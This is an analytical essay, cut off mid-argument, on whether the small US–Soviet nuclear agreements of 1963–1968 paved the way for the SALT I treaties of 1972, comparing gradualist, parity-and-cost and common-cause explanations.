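# Did the small US–Soviet agreements of the 1960s make strategic arms limits possible?

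## The agreements of the 1960s, SALT, and what the causal claim says

Between 1963 and 1968 the United States and the Soviet Union made several limited agreements on nuclear weapons. They set up an emergency telegraph link between their capitals, gave up nuclear tests above ground, promised to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit and drafted a treaty against their spread to other countries. None of these agreements capped the number of missiles on either side. In May 1972, after two and a half years of Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), the two governments accepted limits on their own strategic arms for the first time. Strategic arms are the long-range nuclear weapons that each side could fire at the other's homeland, together with the defences against them. The small agreements came first, but they may not have helped to produce the large one. This matters to anyone who hopes to build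 agreements on artificial intelligence step by step, for whom the sequence is an obvious precedent now that the United States and China have agreed on a channel for AI incidents.

On the day the two governments signed the first of the small agreements of the 1960s, Kennedy (1963), in *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, called it "a limited but practical step forward" and hoped that "more encompassing measures" would follow. Seven weeks later he asked the Senate to approve the test ban treaty. *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (Kennedy, 1963) described it as the first concrete result of eighteen years of American effort, and one that might lead to more. He was trying to win support for the treaty, and these statements are evidence of what he intended, not of what the agreements led to.

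### What the small agreements required

The Hotline agreement of 20 June 1963 was a memorandum about telegraph equipment. It required each government to keep its end of the link running and deliver incoming messages promptly to its head of government (Federation of American Scientists (FAS), *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America*, 1963). The link used a wire circuit through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier in reserve (Aerospace Corporation, 2021). Neither side had to send messages or change its forces. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), the government office founded in 1961 to pursue such agreements, wrote in its history of the Johnson years that Washington had offered the link in 1962 as part of a package that also included advance notice of major military movements, observation posts and an exchange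 of military missions. Moscow accepted the link and declined the rest, at least outside a scheme for general disarmament.

The Partial Test Ban followed on 5 August 1963, with Britain as the third original party. The text in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* (1964) forbids any nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, in space or under water, and any nuclear explosion elsewhere that spreads radioactive debris beyond the country's own borders. Underground tests that kept their debris within those borders remained legal, as did designing, building and deploying new weapons. Underground tests were left out because the parties disagreed over inspection. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans and British wanted seven on-site inspections a year, but the Soviets would accept no more than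 three. According to U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency staff, the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, then settled for a ban in the three environments that needed no inspectors.

In *Question of general and complete disarmament* (1963), a resolution adopted on 17 October, the UN General Assembly welcomed the stated intention of the United States and the Soviet Union not to station nuclear weapons in space and called on all states to refrain from doing so. Such resolutions carry political weight but no legal force. The Americans gave up little, since by ACDA's account they had no plans to put nuclear weapons there. They also did not insist on verification because, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, they judged their own space-tracking systems good enough to detect a violation.

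The Outer Space Treaty of 27 January 1967 turned that promise into law. Its parties may not place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the Moon or anywhere else in space, and they may not build bases, test weapons or hold manoeuvres on the Moon and other celestial bodies. But a missile on its way to a target only passes through space, and Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance* notes that the treaty does not prohibit such launches. The treaty therefore did not limit either side's missile force. It also allowed reconnaissance satellites, which SALT would later depend on, because its rule about exclusively peaceful use applies to celestial bodies and not to orbit.

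The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), opened for signature on 1 July 1968, puts most of its burden on countries other than the United States and the Soviet Union. According to the text in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, and states that had exploded one before 1967 agree not to hand them over or help others make them. Only Article VI covers the two powers' own arsenals, and it requires them to pursue negotiations "in good faith" on ending the arms race. The historian Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, stresses that the verb "pursue" does not oblige the parties to conclude any such measures.

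### What SALT I limited

A launcher is the silo or submarine tube from which a missile is fired, and a warhead is the nuclear explosive that the missile carries. Negotiators in 1972 counted launchers, which satellites can photograph. But a country can multiply its warheads without building new silos by using MIRVs (multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles), which allow one missile to carry several warheads and aim each at a different target. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system shoots down incoming missiles. The two governments treated offence and defence together because a country facing a nationwide defence has reason to build more missiles to get through it.

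SALT I consisted of two agreements signed in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty, reproduced in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Treaty Between the United States of America* (1972), banned nationwide missile defences. Each side could keep two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of missile silos, with at most 100 interceptors at each. The treaty also banned ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers, and it had no expiry date. A 1974 protocol cut each side's allowance to one site.

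The Interim Agreement on offensive arms was to last five years. The official American commentary in Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement Between the United States of America* (2021) gives its numbers. ICBMs are land-based intercontinental missiles.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers, including those under construction | 1,054 | about 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers, base level | 656 | 740 |
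| Submarine launchers, ceiling | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines, ceiling | 44 | 62 |

To go from the base level to the ceiling, a side had to dismantle one older launcher for each new submarine tube. The Soviet ICBM figure is an American estimate, and the Arms Control Association's *Fifty Years Ago, the First Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Began* (2019) gives 1,607 instead. The figures can differ because the agreement contains no ICBM total. Instead, the parties agreed not to start any new fixed silos after 1 July 1972.

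At base levels the table adds up to 1,710 American launchers and roughly 2,358 Soviet ones. This was a better bargain for Washington than it looks from the totals, because the negotiators did not limit bombers, where the United States was well ahead, or the number of warheads, which it was increasing with MIRVs. They could not agree on mobile ICBMs. Both sides could modernise their missiles, provided that they enlarged no silo by more than 10 to 15 percent and converted no launcher for light missiles into one for heavy missiles. The official commentary describes the result as a "holding action" to buy time for further talks, which seems fair.

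Both agreements rely on national technical means for verification. Each side checks the other with its own satellites and sensors and sends no inspectors. The parties promised not to interfere with those means or deliberately hide things from them, and they created a Standing Consultative Commission to discuss doubtful cases.

### Timeline, 1963–1972

The dates of the talks follow the historians Garrity and Mahan, in *Nixon and Arms Control*.

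- 20 June 1963: the two governments sign the Hotline memorandum.
- 5 August 1963: they sign the Partial Test Ban, with Britain. It enters into force on 10 October.
- 17 October 1963: the UN General Assembly adopts its resolution on weapons in orbit.
- 21 January 1964: President Lyndon Johnson proposes a verified freeze on strategic arms. Moscow does not take it up.
- 27 January 1967: the Outer Space Treaty opens for signature.
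- 1967: Johnson and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, discuss strategic limits at Glassboro, New Jersey.
- July 1968: the NPT opens for signature on the 1st, and Johnson announces that talks on strategic arms will begin.
- August 1968: Soviet forces invade Czechoslovakia, and the planned talks fall through.
- 17 November 1969: SALT opens in Helsinki under President Richard Nixon.
- 20 May 1971: the two governments announce that they will pair an ABM treaty with limits on offensive arms.
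- 30 September 1971: they sign agreements on preventing accidental war and on improving the Hotline.
- 26 May 1972: they sign SALT I. It enters into force on 3 October.

### What "paved the way" can mean

The claim that the small agreements paved the way for SALT could mean any of four things, each of which needs different evidence.

One version of the claim is that SALT could not have happened without the small agreements. This is the strongest version and the hardest to establish, because it requires ruling out every other route to the same result. For example, two governments that each wanted a freeze for their own reasons, and could count each other's silos by satellite, might have agreed to one without any earlier practice.

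The record goes against sufficiency, the claim that the small agreements were enough to bring about SALT. Johnson proposed his freeze in January 1964, when the Hotline, the Partial Test Ban and the UN resolution were all less than a year old. Moscow objected to the inspections, and ACDA's historians concluded that the Soviet Union would not accept measures that preserved American nuclear superiority. The set of agreements was still incomplete in 1964, which a defender of the claim could offer as the reason the proposal failed. But both powers had signed the remaining agreements, the Outer Space Treaty and the NPT, by August 1968, and the invasion of Czechoslovakia still delayed SALT by more than a year.

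The claim might mean only that the small agreements made SALT happen sooner. Even a year can matter when weapons are changing. According to the reference article *SALT Treaties*, the delay in starting talks from autumn 1968 to late 1969 gave the United States time to test deployable MIRVs, five years ahead of the Soviet Union, and as a result SALT placed no restrictions on them. An earlier start might not have changed this.

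Garrity and Mahan report that Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger rejected a ban on MIRVs when other officials pressed for one, so extra time would have helped only if the administration had wanted a ban.

The last possible meaning is that SALT would have come anyway, but the earlier agreements shaped its form. The withdrawal clause is a small example. A party to the Partial Test Ban may leave if "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The NPT and both SALT agreements use nearly the same words, though the SALT agreements of 1972 changed the notice period from three months to six. Evidence like this is fairly easy to find, which is a reason to treat it with care. A borrowed clause shows that the drafters used the earlier text, but not that they would have failed to reach an agreement without it.

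### Three channels

If the small agreements did have an effect, it had to reach the SALT negotiators somehow, and there are three proposed channels.

Trust is the most familiar explanation. Each government watches the other keep a minor promise and becomes more willing to rely on a major one. If this happened, officials' private assessments of the other side should have improved, and they should have asked for less proof. SALT I is ambiguous evidence of this, because its lack of inspectors may reflect either confidence in the other party or satellites good enough to make confidence unnecessary.

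Negotiating habits are skills that two governments can acquire even if they distrust each other completely. Diplomats learn which subjects to set aside and what wording the other government will accept. Evidence of this learning would be clauses and working methods reused in later negotiations.

The third channel is organisations, meaning the offices, staff and files that outlast a single negotiation. The American ones included ACDA and the Committee of Principals, where the secretaries of state and defence and other senior officials settled arms control policy. This channel could have operated in Washington alone, without any change in Moscow.

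A documented link between an early agreement and SALT may also show SALT helping the smaller agreement, which would not support the causal claim. FAS's *Hotline* recounts that the SALT delegations set up a working group on improving the Hotline, and that the group's work led to the agreement of September 1971.

### Three views and their predictions

The gradualist view is that the small agreements built the trust, habits and organisations that made SALT possible, and that without those agreements SALT would have come later or not at all.

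On the parity-and-cost view, SALT resulted from the expense of the arms race and from parity, a rough equality in strategic arms that leaves neither side with a usable advantage. On this view, SALT would have happened without the small agreements.

On the common-cause view, the same political interests produced both the small agreements and SALT. Cameron, for instance, traces the Partial Test Ban, the NPT and SALT to worries the two powers shared about a nuclear-armed West Germany, the spread of nuclear weapons, and growing restlessness within both alliances.

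| | Timing of SALT | Soviet behaviour before parity | Who negotiated SALT, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradualist | After enough small agreements have accumulated | More willingness to discuss strategic limits after each agreement, even from behind | Veterans of the earlier talks, using methods they had already tried |
| Parity-and-cost | When Soviet forces catch up and the bills mount | Refusal of any freeze that locks in an American lead, whatever else Moscow signs | Whoever controls forces and budgets; earlier experience is optional |
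| Common-cause | When shared political worries become pressing | Agreement where Moscow shares the worry, refusal elsewhere | Political leaders, trading arms limits against other business such as Berlin |

All three views are compatible with small agreements in 1963 and a large one in 1972, so the order of events cannot show which is right. Soviet behaviour before parity is a better test. The parity-and-cost view predicts the Soviet refusal of 1964, while gradualists have to explain it as coming too early in the process.

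The United States negotiated SALT I through two channels. Gerard Smith, the director of ACDA, led the American delegation from the opening session in Helsinki, as a gradualist would expect. But Kissinger and the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, worked out the central bargain of May 1971 in a back channel, and Garrity and Mahan show that Nixon and Kissinger hid that channel from Smith. The delegations then had to turn the bargain into treaty text, so the earlier agreements may have mattered more to the drafting of SALT I than to the decision to have it.

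## The gradualist view: small agreements made large ones possible

Gradualists think suspicion was the main obstacle to an agreement on missiles in the early 1960s. Matthew Bunn, a scholar of nuclear policy, writes in the Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) that the United States and the Soviet Union shared an interest in avoiding nuclear war and limiting the cost of the arms race, but that mistrust distorted how each side saw the other's proposals. If that is right, a government that wants a large agreement has to reduce the suspicion first, in a way that is safe even if the suspicion turns out to be justified.

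### Osgood's graduated steps

Charles Osgood, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, proposed such a way in his book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961) reports one of the talks he gave on the idea before the book came out. He told his audience that each hostile move in the Cold War drew a matching military move from the other side and confirmed each side's picture of the other as a bogeyman. Disarmament talks seemed futile in that atmosphere. But he found some hope in how quickly the two governments copied each other's threats, because they might also copy restraint.

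He called the strategy GRIT, for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. Osgood (1983), in *Psycho-Social Dynamics and the Prospects for Mankind*, gave ten rules for it, which come down to this procedure:

1. The government that starts keeps enough nuclear and conventional force to answer an attack, so that no single concession leaves it exposed.
2. It announces a small concession in advance, presents it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invites the other side to respond in some form. It does not specify the response, because that would sound like a demand with a threat behind it.
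3. It carries out the concession on schedule, whether or not the other side has promised anything, and makes it as easy to verify as possible.
4. If the other side responds in kind, the next concession can be larger. If not, the first government keeps making concessions of about the same size for a considerable time.
5. It varies the subject and the region, so that it does not seem to be pressing the opponent on one sensitive point.

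These rules came after the 1962 book. Clinton St. Quarterly (1987) quotes six rules from the original, including one that the opponent should be unable to predict an initiative before it is announced. Sarah Bidgood, a specialist in nuclear nonproliferation, notes that Osgood's later versions put much more weight on protecting the government that goes first in case the other side defects.

The central claim is that a returned concession makes a larger one safer, partly because it gives the first government some evidence of the other's intentions. Osgood also thought that reciprocating voluntarily changes the responder and conciliates him more than anything else could. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a government sees a one in ten chance that its rival will exploit a concession, in which case it would lose 10 units of security. The expected loss is 1 unit. If several returned concessions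 lower the chance to one in twenty, the government can risk 20 units for the same expected loss. In Osgood's wording, relative risk stays roughly constant while the concessions grow.

The argument is weakest in assuming that the chance of exploitation keeps falling as the stakes rise. Bidgood cites an objection by Nicholas Wheeler, who studies trust between states. Nothing in GRIT ensures that a government that behaved well over small matters will do so over large ones, where it has more to gain from opportunism. A patient opponent could return several small concessions to draw out a large one. Osgood's safeguard is the first rule, under which a government never gives up its ability to retaliate. That limits the damage from a betrayal, but it also limits how far the two sides can go on goodwill alone. Beyond that point they need another assurance, such as inspectors or satellites.

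### The exchange of 1963

Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist who favoured a similar strategy, used the events of June to November 1963 as a test of the theory in "The Kennedy Experiment" (1967). He later summarised the opening moves in The Diplomat's *Strategic Reassurance* (2014). With Osgood's account of the bomber announcement and the agreements already described, the sequence runs:

- 10 June: in a speech at American University in Washington, Kennedy announces that the United States is stopping nuclear tests in the atmosphere and will not resume them unless another country tests.
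- Soviet reply: *Izvestia* and *Pravda*, with a combined circulation of 10 million, print the speech in full, and Soviet jammers let the Voice of America broadcast it.
- 11 June: the Soviet Union drops its objection to sending UN observers to Yemen. The United States then drops its objection to restoring the full status of Hungary's delegation at the UN.
- 15 June: Khrushchev welcomes Kennedy's initiative and says that he has ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers.
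- 20 June, 5 August and 17 October: the Hotline memorandum, the Partial Test Ban and the UN resolution on weapons in orbit follow.

The speech fits Osgood's rules fairly well. Kennedy announced a concession that others could check, and he did not make it conditional on a Soviet response. He also promised to seek a relaxation of tensions "without relaxing our guard". Communication Currents, a magazine about public communication, highlights this line, which could summarize Osgood's first rule.

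Etzioni concluded that the critics' warnings had not come true. Washington's problem was instead that Moscow began to offer its own initiatives, and the administration had to match them or let the new mood fade. By autumn the exchange was stalling. In the passages that Clinton St. Quarterly quotes, Etzioni blames high public expectations in the West, bitter objections from allies, especially West Germany, and the approach of an election year. On this account, the process stopped because American leaders feared losing control of it, not because the Soviet Union had abused it.

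Osgood's own verdict was also favourable. He wrote that each side answered most of the other's initiatives, roughly in proportion. He added, from recollection rather than measurement, that nobody who lived through those months would deny that American attitudes towards Russians had become warmer.

But Clinton St. Quarterly, which is sympathetic to the strategy, concedes that the gestures did not close off either side's future options. Both could have gone back to testing or building bombers. The exchange therefore tested the theory only with small concessions, where it is easiest to believe, and ended before either government had to make one large enough to test Wheeler's objection.

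It is also doubtful that anyone was deliberately testing Osgood's strategy, GRIT. Bunn writes that Kennedy was familiar with Osgood's book. Bidgood found it listed in two boxes of Kennedy's papers, once with the name of the Michigan man who had mailed it, but this is stronger evidence that the book arrived than that Kennedy read it. More direct evidence comes from McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser. According to Clinton St. Quarterly, he said in the 1980s that he had only recently heard of GRIT and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech. Bundy's account does not contradict the claim that gestures drew replies. But an improvised exchange is a weaker test of GRIT, because Osgood insisted on a clear, sustained and publicly declared shift in policy.

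The dates are also a problem for the gradualists, because at least two of the results they credit to the exchange were already on their way when it began. Etzioni says Moscow "suddenly agreed to" the Hotline ten days after the speech. But Washington had offered the link a year earlier, and it is hard to believe that technicians on both sides settled its cable and radio routes in ten days. Kennedy also used the speech to announce that test ban talks would soon begin in Moscow, so the governments had agreed to negotiate before he made the first gesture.

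### The objection from Cuba

The obvious alternative explanation is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. If the crisis frightened the two leaders into wanting agreements, the gestures of June 1963 were a result of that change, not its cause. Many writers on the period make a similar argument. Wenger and Suri (2000), in *The Nuclear Revolution, Social Dissent, and the Evolution of Détente*, describe how the dangers of the Berlin, Taiwan and Cuban crises led policymakers on both sides to look for common interests, and they find no serious willingness on either side to risk nuclear war after Cuba. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* suggests that the crisis may have pushed Kennedy and Khrushchev to finish the test ban negotiations. An essay in The New York Review of Books adds that Khrushchev was desperate to escape the cost of the arms race.

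A gradualist can answer that more than seven months passed between the crisis and Kennedy's speech, and that fear alone had not produced a treaty in that time. An American official interviewed by WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, recalled that William Foster, then director of ACDA, kept to his instructions to ask for seven inspections a year, and the two sides remained deadlocked. The next important signal the official recalled was a speech in East Berlin in which Khrushchev showed continuing Soviet interest. The official took it as a response to Kennedy's speech. On this account, the crisis created the motive for a treaty, and Kennedy's speech gave Khrushchev an opening to pursue one.

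That is plausible, but it gives the gestures a smaller role than the theory requires. The two sides got past the deadlock by leaving out underground tests, so neither had to trust the other more than before. If the gestures of June had built trust, we would expect a compromise on the number of inspections, but the two sides did not reach one.

The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz was a sympathetic critic of the strategy. In *Unilateral Initiatives*, written in 1965, he credited unilateral pressure with bringing about the Hotline and the Partial Test Ban "in some measure", but doubted that the method could go much further. He argued that its advocates treated the Cold War as a clash of wills that better psychology could soften, when it was a conflict of national interests in which many people had a stake, including the workers whose jobs depended on military production.

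### Experts and learning

Emanuel Adler's version of the gradualist case, in *The emergence of cooperation* (1992), does not require the two governments to trust each other. It starts from the fact that nobody had experience of a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed powers. Leaders had to rely on theories about how such a war might start and what would make it less likely, which gave the people who supplied those theories unusual influence. Adler calls them an epistemic community, a network of recognised experts who share certain values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy goal. The American arms control community included physicists, economists and strategists from universities, government committees and the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force.

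In Adler's account, the experts worked out the theory of arms control, and the American government chose it over rival ideas as the basis for negotiating with Moscow. The ideas then spread to the Soviet Union, and the ABM Treaty of 1972 embodied them. He means this as a challenge to structural realism, which explains international politics by the distribution of power.

The most important idea for SALT was that missile defences can make both sides less safe, because each side responds to the other's defences by building more missiles. Adler quotes Jerome Wiesner, a science adviser to Eisenhower and Kennedy, who reached a related conclusion as staff director of a government study of civil and military defence. Wiesner became convinced that no American effort could prevent an enormous loss of life in a nuclear war as long as the Soviet Union was prepared to match that effort.

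There is some evidence that this idea spread through meetings between scientists. In early 1964 two American scientists, Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann, presented a paper on missile defence and the arms race in Udaipur, India, at one of the Pugwash conferences, which had brought together scientists from East and West since 1957. A Soviet–American study group on disarmament met from 1965 for ten years. Soviet political leaders were slower to take up the argument. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2020), when Johnson's team put it to Kosygin at Glassboro in June 1967, the Soviet leaders were baffled that limiting defences could be good, presumably because the Soviet military had kept such questions to itself. By May 1972 they had accepted the argument and signed the ABM Treaty.

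This is better evidence than the 1963 gestures because it concerns an idea that SALT used and shows Soviet leaders changing their position on it. It does not show that the idea was decisive. Adler lists other reasons for Soviet leaders to sign, including the American lead in technology, the arrival of MIRVs, a wish to make parity official and the hope of moving money into the civilian economy. For those reasons, they might have accepted limits on defences even if they found the American theory unconvincing.

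Of the three channels, Adler's argument mainly supports organisations, since the experts needed committees, agencies and regular meetings to have an effect. But it supports the gradualist view less than it first appears to, because the experts' theory and organisations came before the Hotline. The strategist Colin Gray, whom Adler cites, dates the invention of arms control theory to 1958–60, the Committee of Principals dates from August 1958, and the Pugwash meetings are older still. The experts may therefore have helped to produce both the small agreements and SALT, in which case the small agreements need not have contributed to SALT. For Adler's account to support the gradualist view, the agreements of 1963–1968 must have strengthened the community of experts, for example by giving it more standing in Washington or more contacts in Moscow. Osgood's career is a small example of this, as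 Bidgood notes that he sat on ACDA's Social Science Advisory Board from 1964 to 1971.

The political scientist Joseph Nye's argument is closer to the idea that small agreements built negotiating habits. "Nuclear Learning" (1987), as Adler summarises it, treats US–Soviet security agreements as an incomplete mosaic of partial arrangements, each with its own rules. The two governments learned from these arrangements what security negotiations require and which kinds of rules can work. Some also established reciprocity as a practice, gave each side the information it needed for compliance, and created stable expectations, including that diplomacy should continue during a crisis.

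The invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 counts against the last of these, because it interrupted diplomacy despite five years of smaller agreements. A defender of Nye could say that the interruption lasted only about fifteen months, which was short by the standards of the 1950s. The kind of learning he describes certainly took place at some point. The Foreign Policy Research Institute credits a decade of negotiations with producing a small group of experts on each side who worked out the terms, definitions and counting rules behind the treaties of the Reagan and Gorbachev years. But much of that experience came from SALT itself. It is good evidence that negotiators learn from one agreement how to write the next, but weaker evidence that anyone learned enough from the hotline and the test ban to make SALT possible.

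### From 1963 to SALT

Osgood's and Etzioni's accounts end in November 1963, six years before SALT opened. Bunn complains that Etzioni missed the reciprocal initiatives that continued under Johnson. In *Progress Unseen* (2006), the historian Hal Brands traces the origins of détente, the easing of US–Soviet relations usually associated with Nixon, to American arms control policy between 1963 and 1968. If he is right, Nixon and Kissinger inherited a process already under way. Wenger and Suri instead see a "little détente" in 1963, stagnation from 1964 to 1968 and a second, higher phase from 1969. Such stagnation is awkward for gradualists, who need whatever the two governments gained in 1963 to have lasted until the end of the decade.

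The economist Thomas Schelling, a founder of arms control theory, gave a gradualist account of the 1960s when he testified to a House subcommittee in March 1969, eight months before SALT opened. In the testimony, which Adler quotes at length, Schelling contrasted the businesslike prospects for strategic talks with the "fantasy and pretense" about general disarmament at the start of the decade. He said people now thought differently, partly because technology had forced them to and partly because they had spent ten years writing, holding hearings, preparing budgets and negotiating with allies and enemies. He was well placed to know, but he also had reason to think that ideas like his had mattered. Even so, he listed negotiation with the Soviet Union as only one of several influences, and he put technology first.

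Osgood would not have welcomed how gradualists use his theory. He wanted disarmament, and he thought that arms control did not really limit the arms race. In 1983 he described SALT I and SALT II as agreements to *increase* nuclear capabilities on both sides. Etzioni recommended reciprocal gestures because they avoid haggling over texts and the need for Senate approval, and SALT involved a great deal of both. Their theory can explain how two hostile governments start negotiating. What the governments then agree on depends more on the skills and ideas that Nye and Adler describe, so the complete gradualist argument has to combine both explanations. A critic could accept its first four premises and still reject the fifth or the sixth.

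1. In the early 1960s, mistrust kept the United States and the Soviet Union from limits on strategic arms that would have served them both.
2. When a government makes a small concession that the other side can verify, and the other side returns it, a somewhat larger concession becomes safer.
3. Between 1963 and 1968 the two governments exchanged such concessions and turned several of them into agreements.
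4. In doing so they built up trust, negotiating habits and organisations, and experts in both countries came to share ideas about what makes nuclear weapons more or less dangerous.
5. These gains carried over from matters where little was at stake to strategic arms, and they survived until 1972.
6. Without them, the two governments would have reached SALT later or not at all.
7. Therefore the small agreements helped to make SALT possible.

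## The parity-and-cost view: SALT came when both sides needed it

Supporters of the parity-and-cost view think SALT did not depend on the small agreements that came before it. A government that is behind in missiles will not sign a freeze, because that would keep it behind, and one that is ahead and can pay to stay ahead has little reason to offer equality. But once the weaker side has caught up and both face large bills for the next generation of weapons, each has a reason to stop, even if it trusts the other no more than before.

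The year 1964 is a good test of this view because the United States proposed strategic limits soon after the first small agreements, even though parity was still years away.

### The freeze offer of 1964

Johnson made the gradualist argument himself on 21 January 1964, less than six months after the Partial Test Ban was signed. In *Statement by the President on the Reopening of the Geneva Disarmament Conference*, Johnson (1964) called the test ban, the hotline and the UN resolution on weapons in space "small steps" in the right direction and said it was time to go further. He proposed that both countries explore a freeze on their long-range bombers and missiles, covering the numbers and types of both offensive and defensive weapons.

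According to the historians of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, officials still had to work out the details of the offer, and they argued in the Committee of Principals over every point. They did not settle how many inspections to demand, what to do about ABMs, or how many missiles each side could go on producing and testing. But they agreed to protect the Multilateral Force, a proposed NATO fleet that would carry nuclear missiles and have multinational crews. They expected a freeze to take three or four years to negotiate, by which time the fleet might exist.

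Soviet diplomats objected first to that fleet and to the omission of shorter-range missiles. They gave a fuller reply on 16 July, when the Soviet delegate, Tsarapkin, told the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament that a freeze would eliminate no weapons and would bring control "not over disarmament, but over armaments" (*Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Ninety-Ninth Meeting*, 1964). He said its inspectors could uncover a country's whole defensive system, which would help only an aggressor. This was an established Soviet position. In March, in a conversation about closed nuclear plants, Dobrynin had told an American official that the traditional policy was "no inspection without actual disarmament" (U.S. State Department, *Arms Control and Disarmament*). In late July, a British minister told Parliament that there had been no progress because the Russians still would not accept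 the proposal (Hansard, 1964).

Tsarapkin spent most of his speech on a Soviet alternative to scrap all bombers. The United States was well ahead in bombers and refused to give them up separately from other weapons. It suggested instead that each side destroy some of its ageing medium bombers, and Moscow replied that this was not serious disarmament.

The two governments had a similar exchange over missiles. Under a plan named after the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, each side would have kept a small "nuclear umbrella" of missiles until the end of general disarmament. ACDA's historians inferred from Soviet statements that this might mean fewer than 100 delivery vehicles each. Washington objected that the plan gave no assurance against hidden stocks and, more basically, that it would require the United States to abandon nuclear superiority and foreign bases at the outset. Washington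 thus refused to give up its lead in the same year that Moscow refused to freeze it. Both refusals are what the parity-and-cost view would lead us to expect, and Moscow's fits the ACDA historians' conclusion that it would not accept measures that preserved American superiority.

That verdict is not quite proved, however. Tsarapkin hinted in private that something might be possible if the Americans dropped their demand for inspections, although he made no counterproposal. If he meant it, Moscow objected more to the inspectors than to the numbers. Washington could have found out by offering a freeze without inspectors, and ACDA drafted such an offer after Khrushchev fell in October 1964. It proposed a two-year halt in building new land-based ICBM and ABM sites, with each side checking the other by its own means. But the Committee of Principals approved no new positions at the time.

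The draft included a temporary halt to new silos, limits on ABM sites and verification without inspectors, all of which became part of SALT I in 1972. American officials had thought of much of that bargain by the end of 1964, so a lack of ideas did not cause the delay.

### When each side wanted talks

American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* notes that in January 1964, the month of the freeze offer, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara described a US nuclear force so superior that it could destroy both the Soviet Union and communist China. The Soviet Union had begun a concerted build-up, mainly of ICBMs, after the Cuban missile crisis, and by 1972 it had more launchers than the United States.

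| | Strategic forces | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | United States well ahead, with 950 Minuteman ICBMs approved for deployment by mid-1966 | Offers a freeze with inspections | Refuses |
| 1966–67 | Soviet build-up under way | Seeks limits, especially on ABMs, but is wary of talks based on parity | Puts off talks |
| 1968 | Soviet build-up continues | Announces talks | Agrees to talks |
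| 1969 | American officials conclude that parity has arrived | Opens SALT | Opens SALT |
| 1972 | 1,054 American ICBM launchers and 656 submarine launchers, against about 1,618 and 740 Soviet ones | Signs SALT I | Signs SALT I |

Soviet behavior fits the parity-and-cost view well, because Moscow refused limits while it was far behind and accepted talks when it had nearly caught up. American behavior fits less well, because Washington wanted limits from 1964, when it was ahead. But the kind of limits Washington would accept changed. A freeze in 1964 would have preserved its lead, whereas by 1969 it was prepared to negotiate without one. According to *SALT II*, an official U.S. Department of Defense history, the Nixon administration entered the talks because the two sides had reached strategic parity.

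That explanation depends on what parity means. The same history defines it as a condition in which each side could absorb a devastating first strike and still do unacceptable damage in return. A country can reach that point with far fewer missiles than its rival, so parity in this sense may come years before equal numbers. American officials still disagreed in the 1970s about what to count. Kissinger compared numbers of launchers and warheads, while James Schlesinger, defense secretary from 1973, thought the important measure was throw weight, the payload a missile can carry, in which the Soviet Union was ahead. If we can choose the measure afterwards, it is too easy to find that parity arrived just before SALT.

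### What the arms race cost the United States

Washington was looking for savings on missiles long before SALT. In December 1963 Johnson's budget director, Gordon, questioned whether the country needed any Minuteman missiles beyond the 950 already approved (*Memorandum from Gordon to President Johnson, December 9*). His proposed changes would have saved $571 million in new spending authority in the 1965 budget. But a president who thinks he has enough missiles can stop buying them without a treaty, so cost explains a treaty only if something prevents the government from economising alone.

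For ABMs, that obstacle was domestic politics. Johnson was paying for the Vietnam War and for the Great Society, his programme of social reform. The historian John Maurer argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) that Johnson wanted to avoid an expensive and unpopular ABM race, but feared that conservatives would punish him if he held back while the Soviet Union went ahead. An agreement with Moscow would solve both problems. *Notes on Meeting with the President in Austin, Texas, December 6, 1966* (1966) records McNamara reporting that he and the Joint Chiefs of Staff still disagreed about five major items, including the ABM system, and presenting a request in the same discussion for an extra $14.7 billion for Vietnam.

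Nixon, unlike Johnson, wanted an ABM system. In March 1969 his defense secretary, Melvin Laird, proposed Safeguard, with a dozen sites across the country. Congress nearly stopped it in August, when the Senate split 50–50 over money for the first phase and Vice President Spiro Agnew had to break the tie.

The close vote changed the Pentagon's position on SALT. Laird and his deputy, David Packard, concluded that Congress would not pay for the full system in the near future. They then began to support a much stricter treaty that would limit the Soviet Union to about what Congress would allow the United States, which was two sites. In April 1970 the American delegation proposed very low limits, and the Soviet side immediately accepted them in principle.

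That summer the Senate seemed willing to pay for more sites if they defended missile fields, and Laird and Packard regretted the offer. By 1971 the Pentagon expected Congress to fund four sites, so it wanted four American sites for every Soviet one. This is the best evidence for the American half of the cost argument, because the Pentagon moved towards strict limits and then away from them as its forecast of congressional funding changed, while the military case for ABMs stayed much the same.

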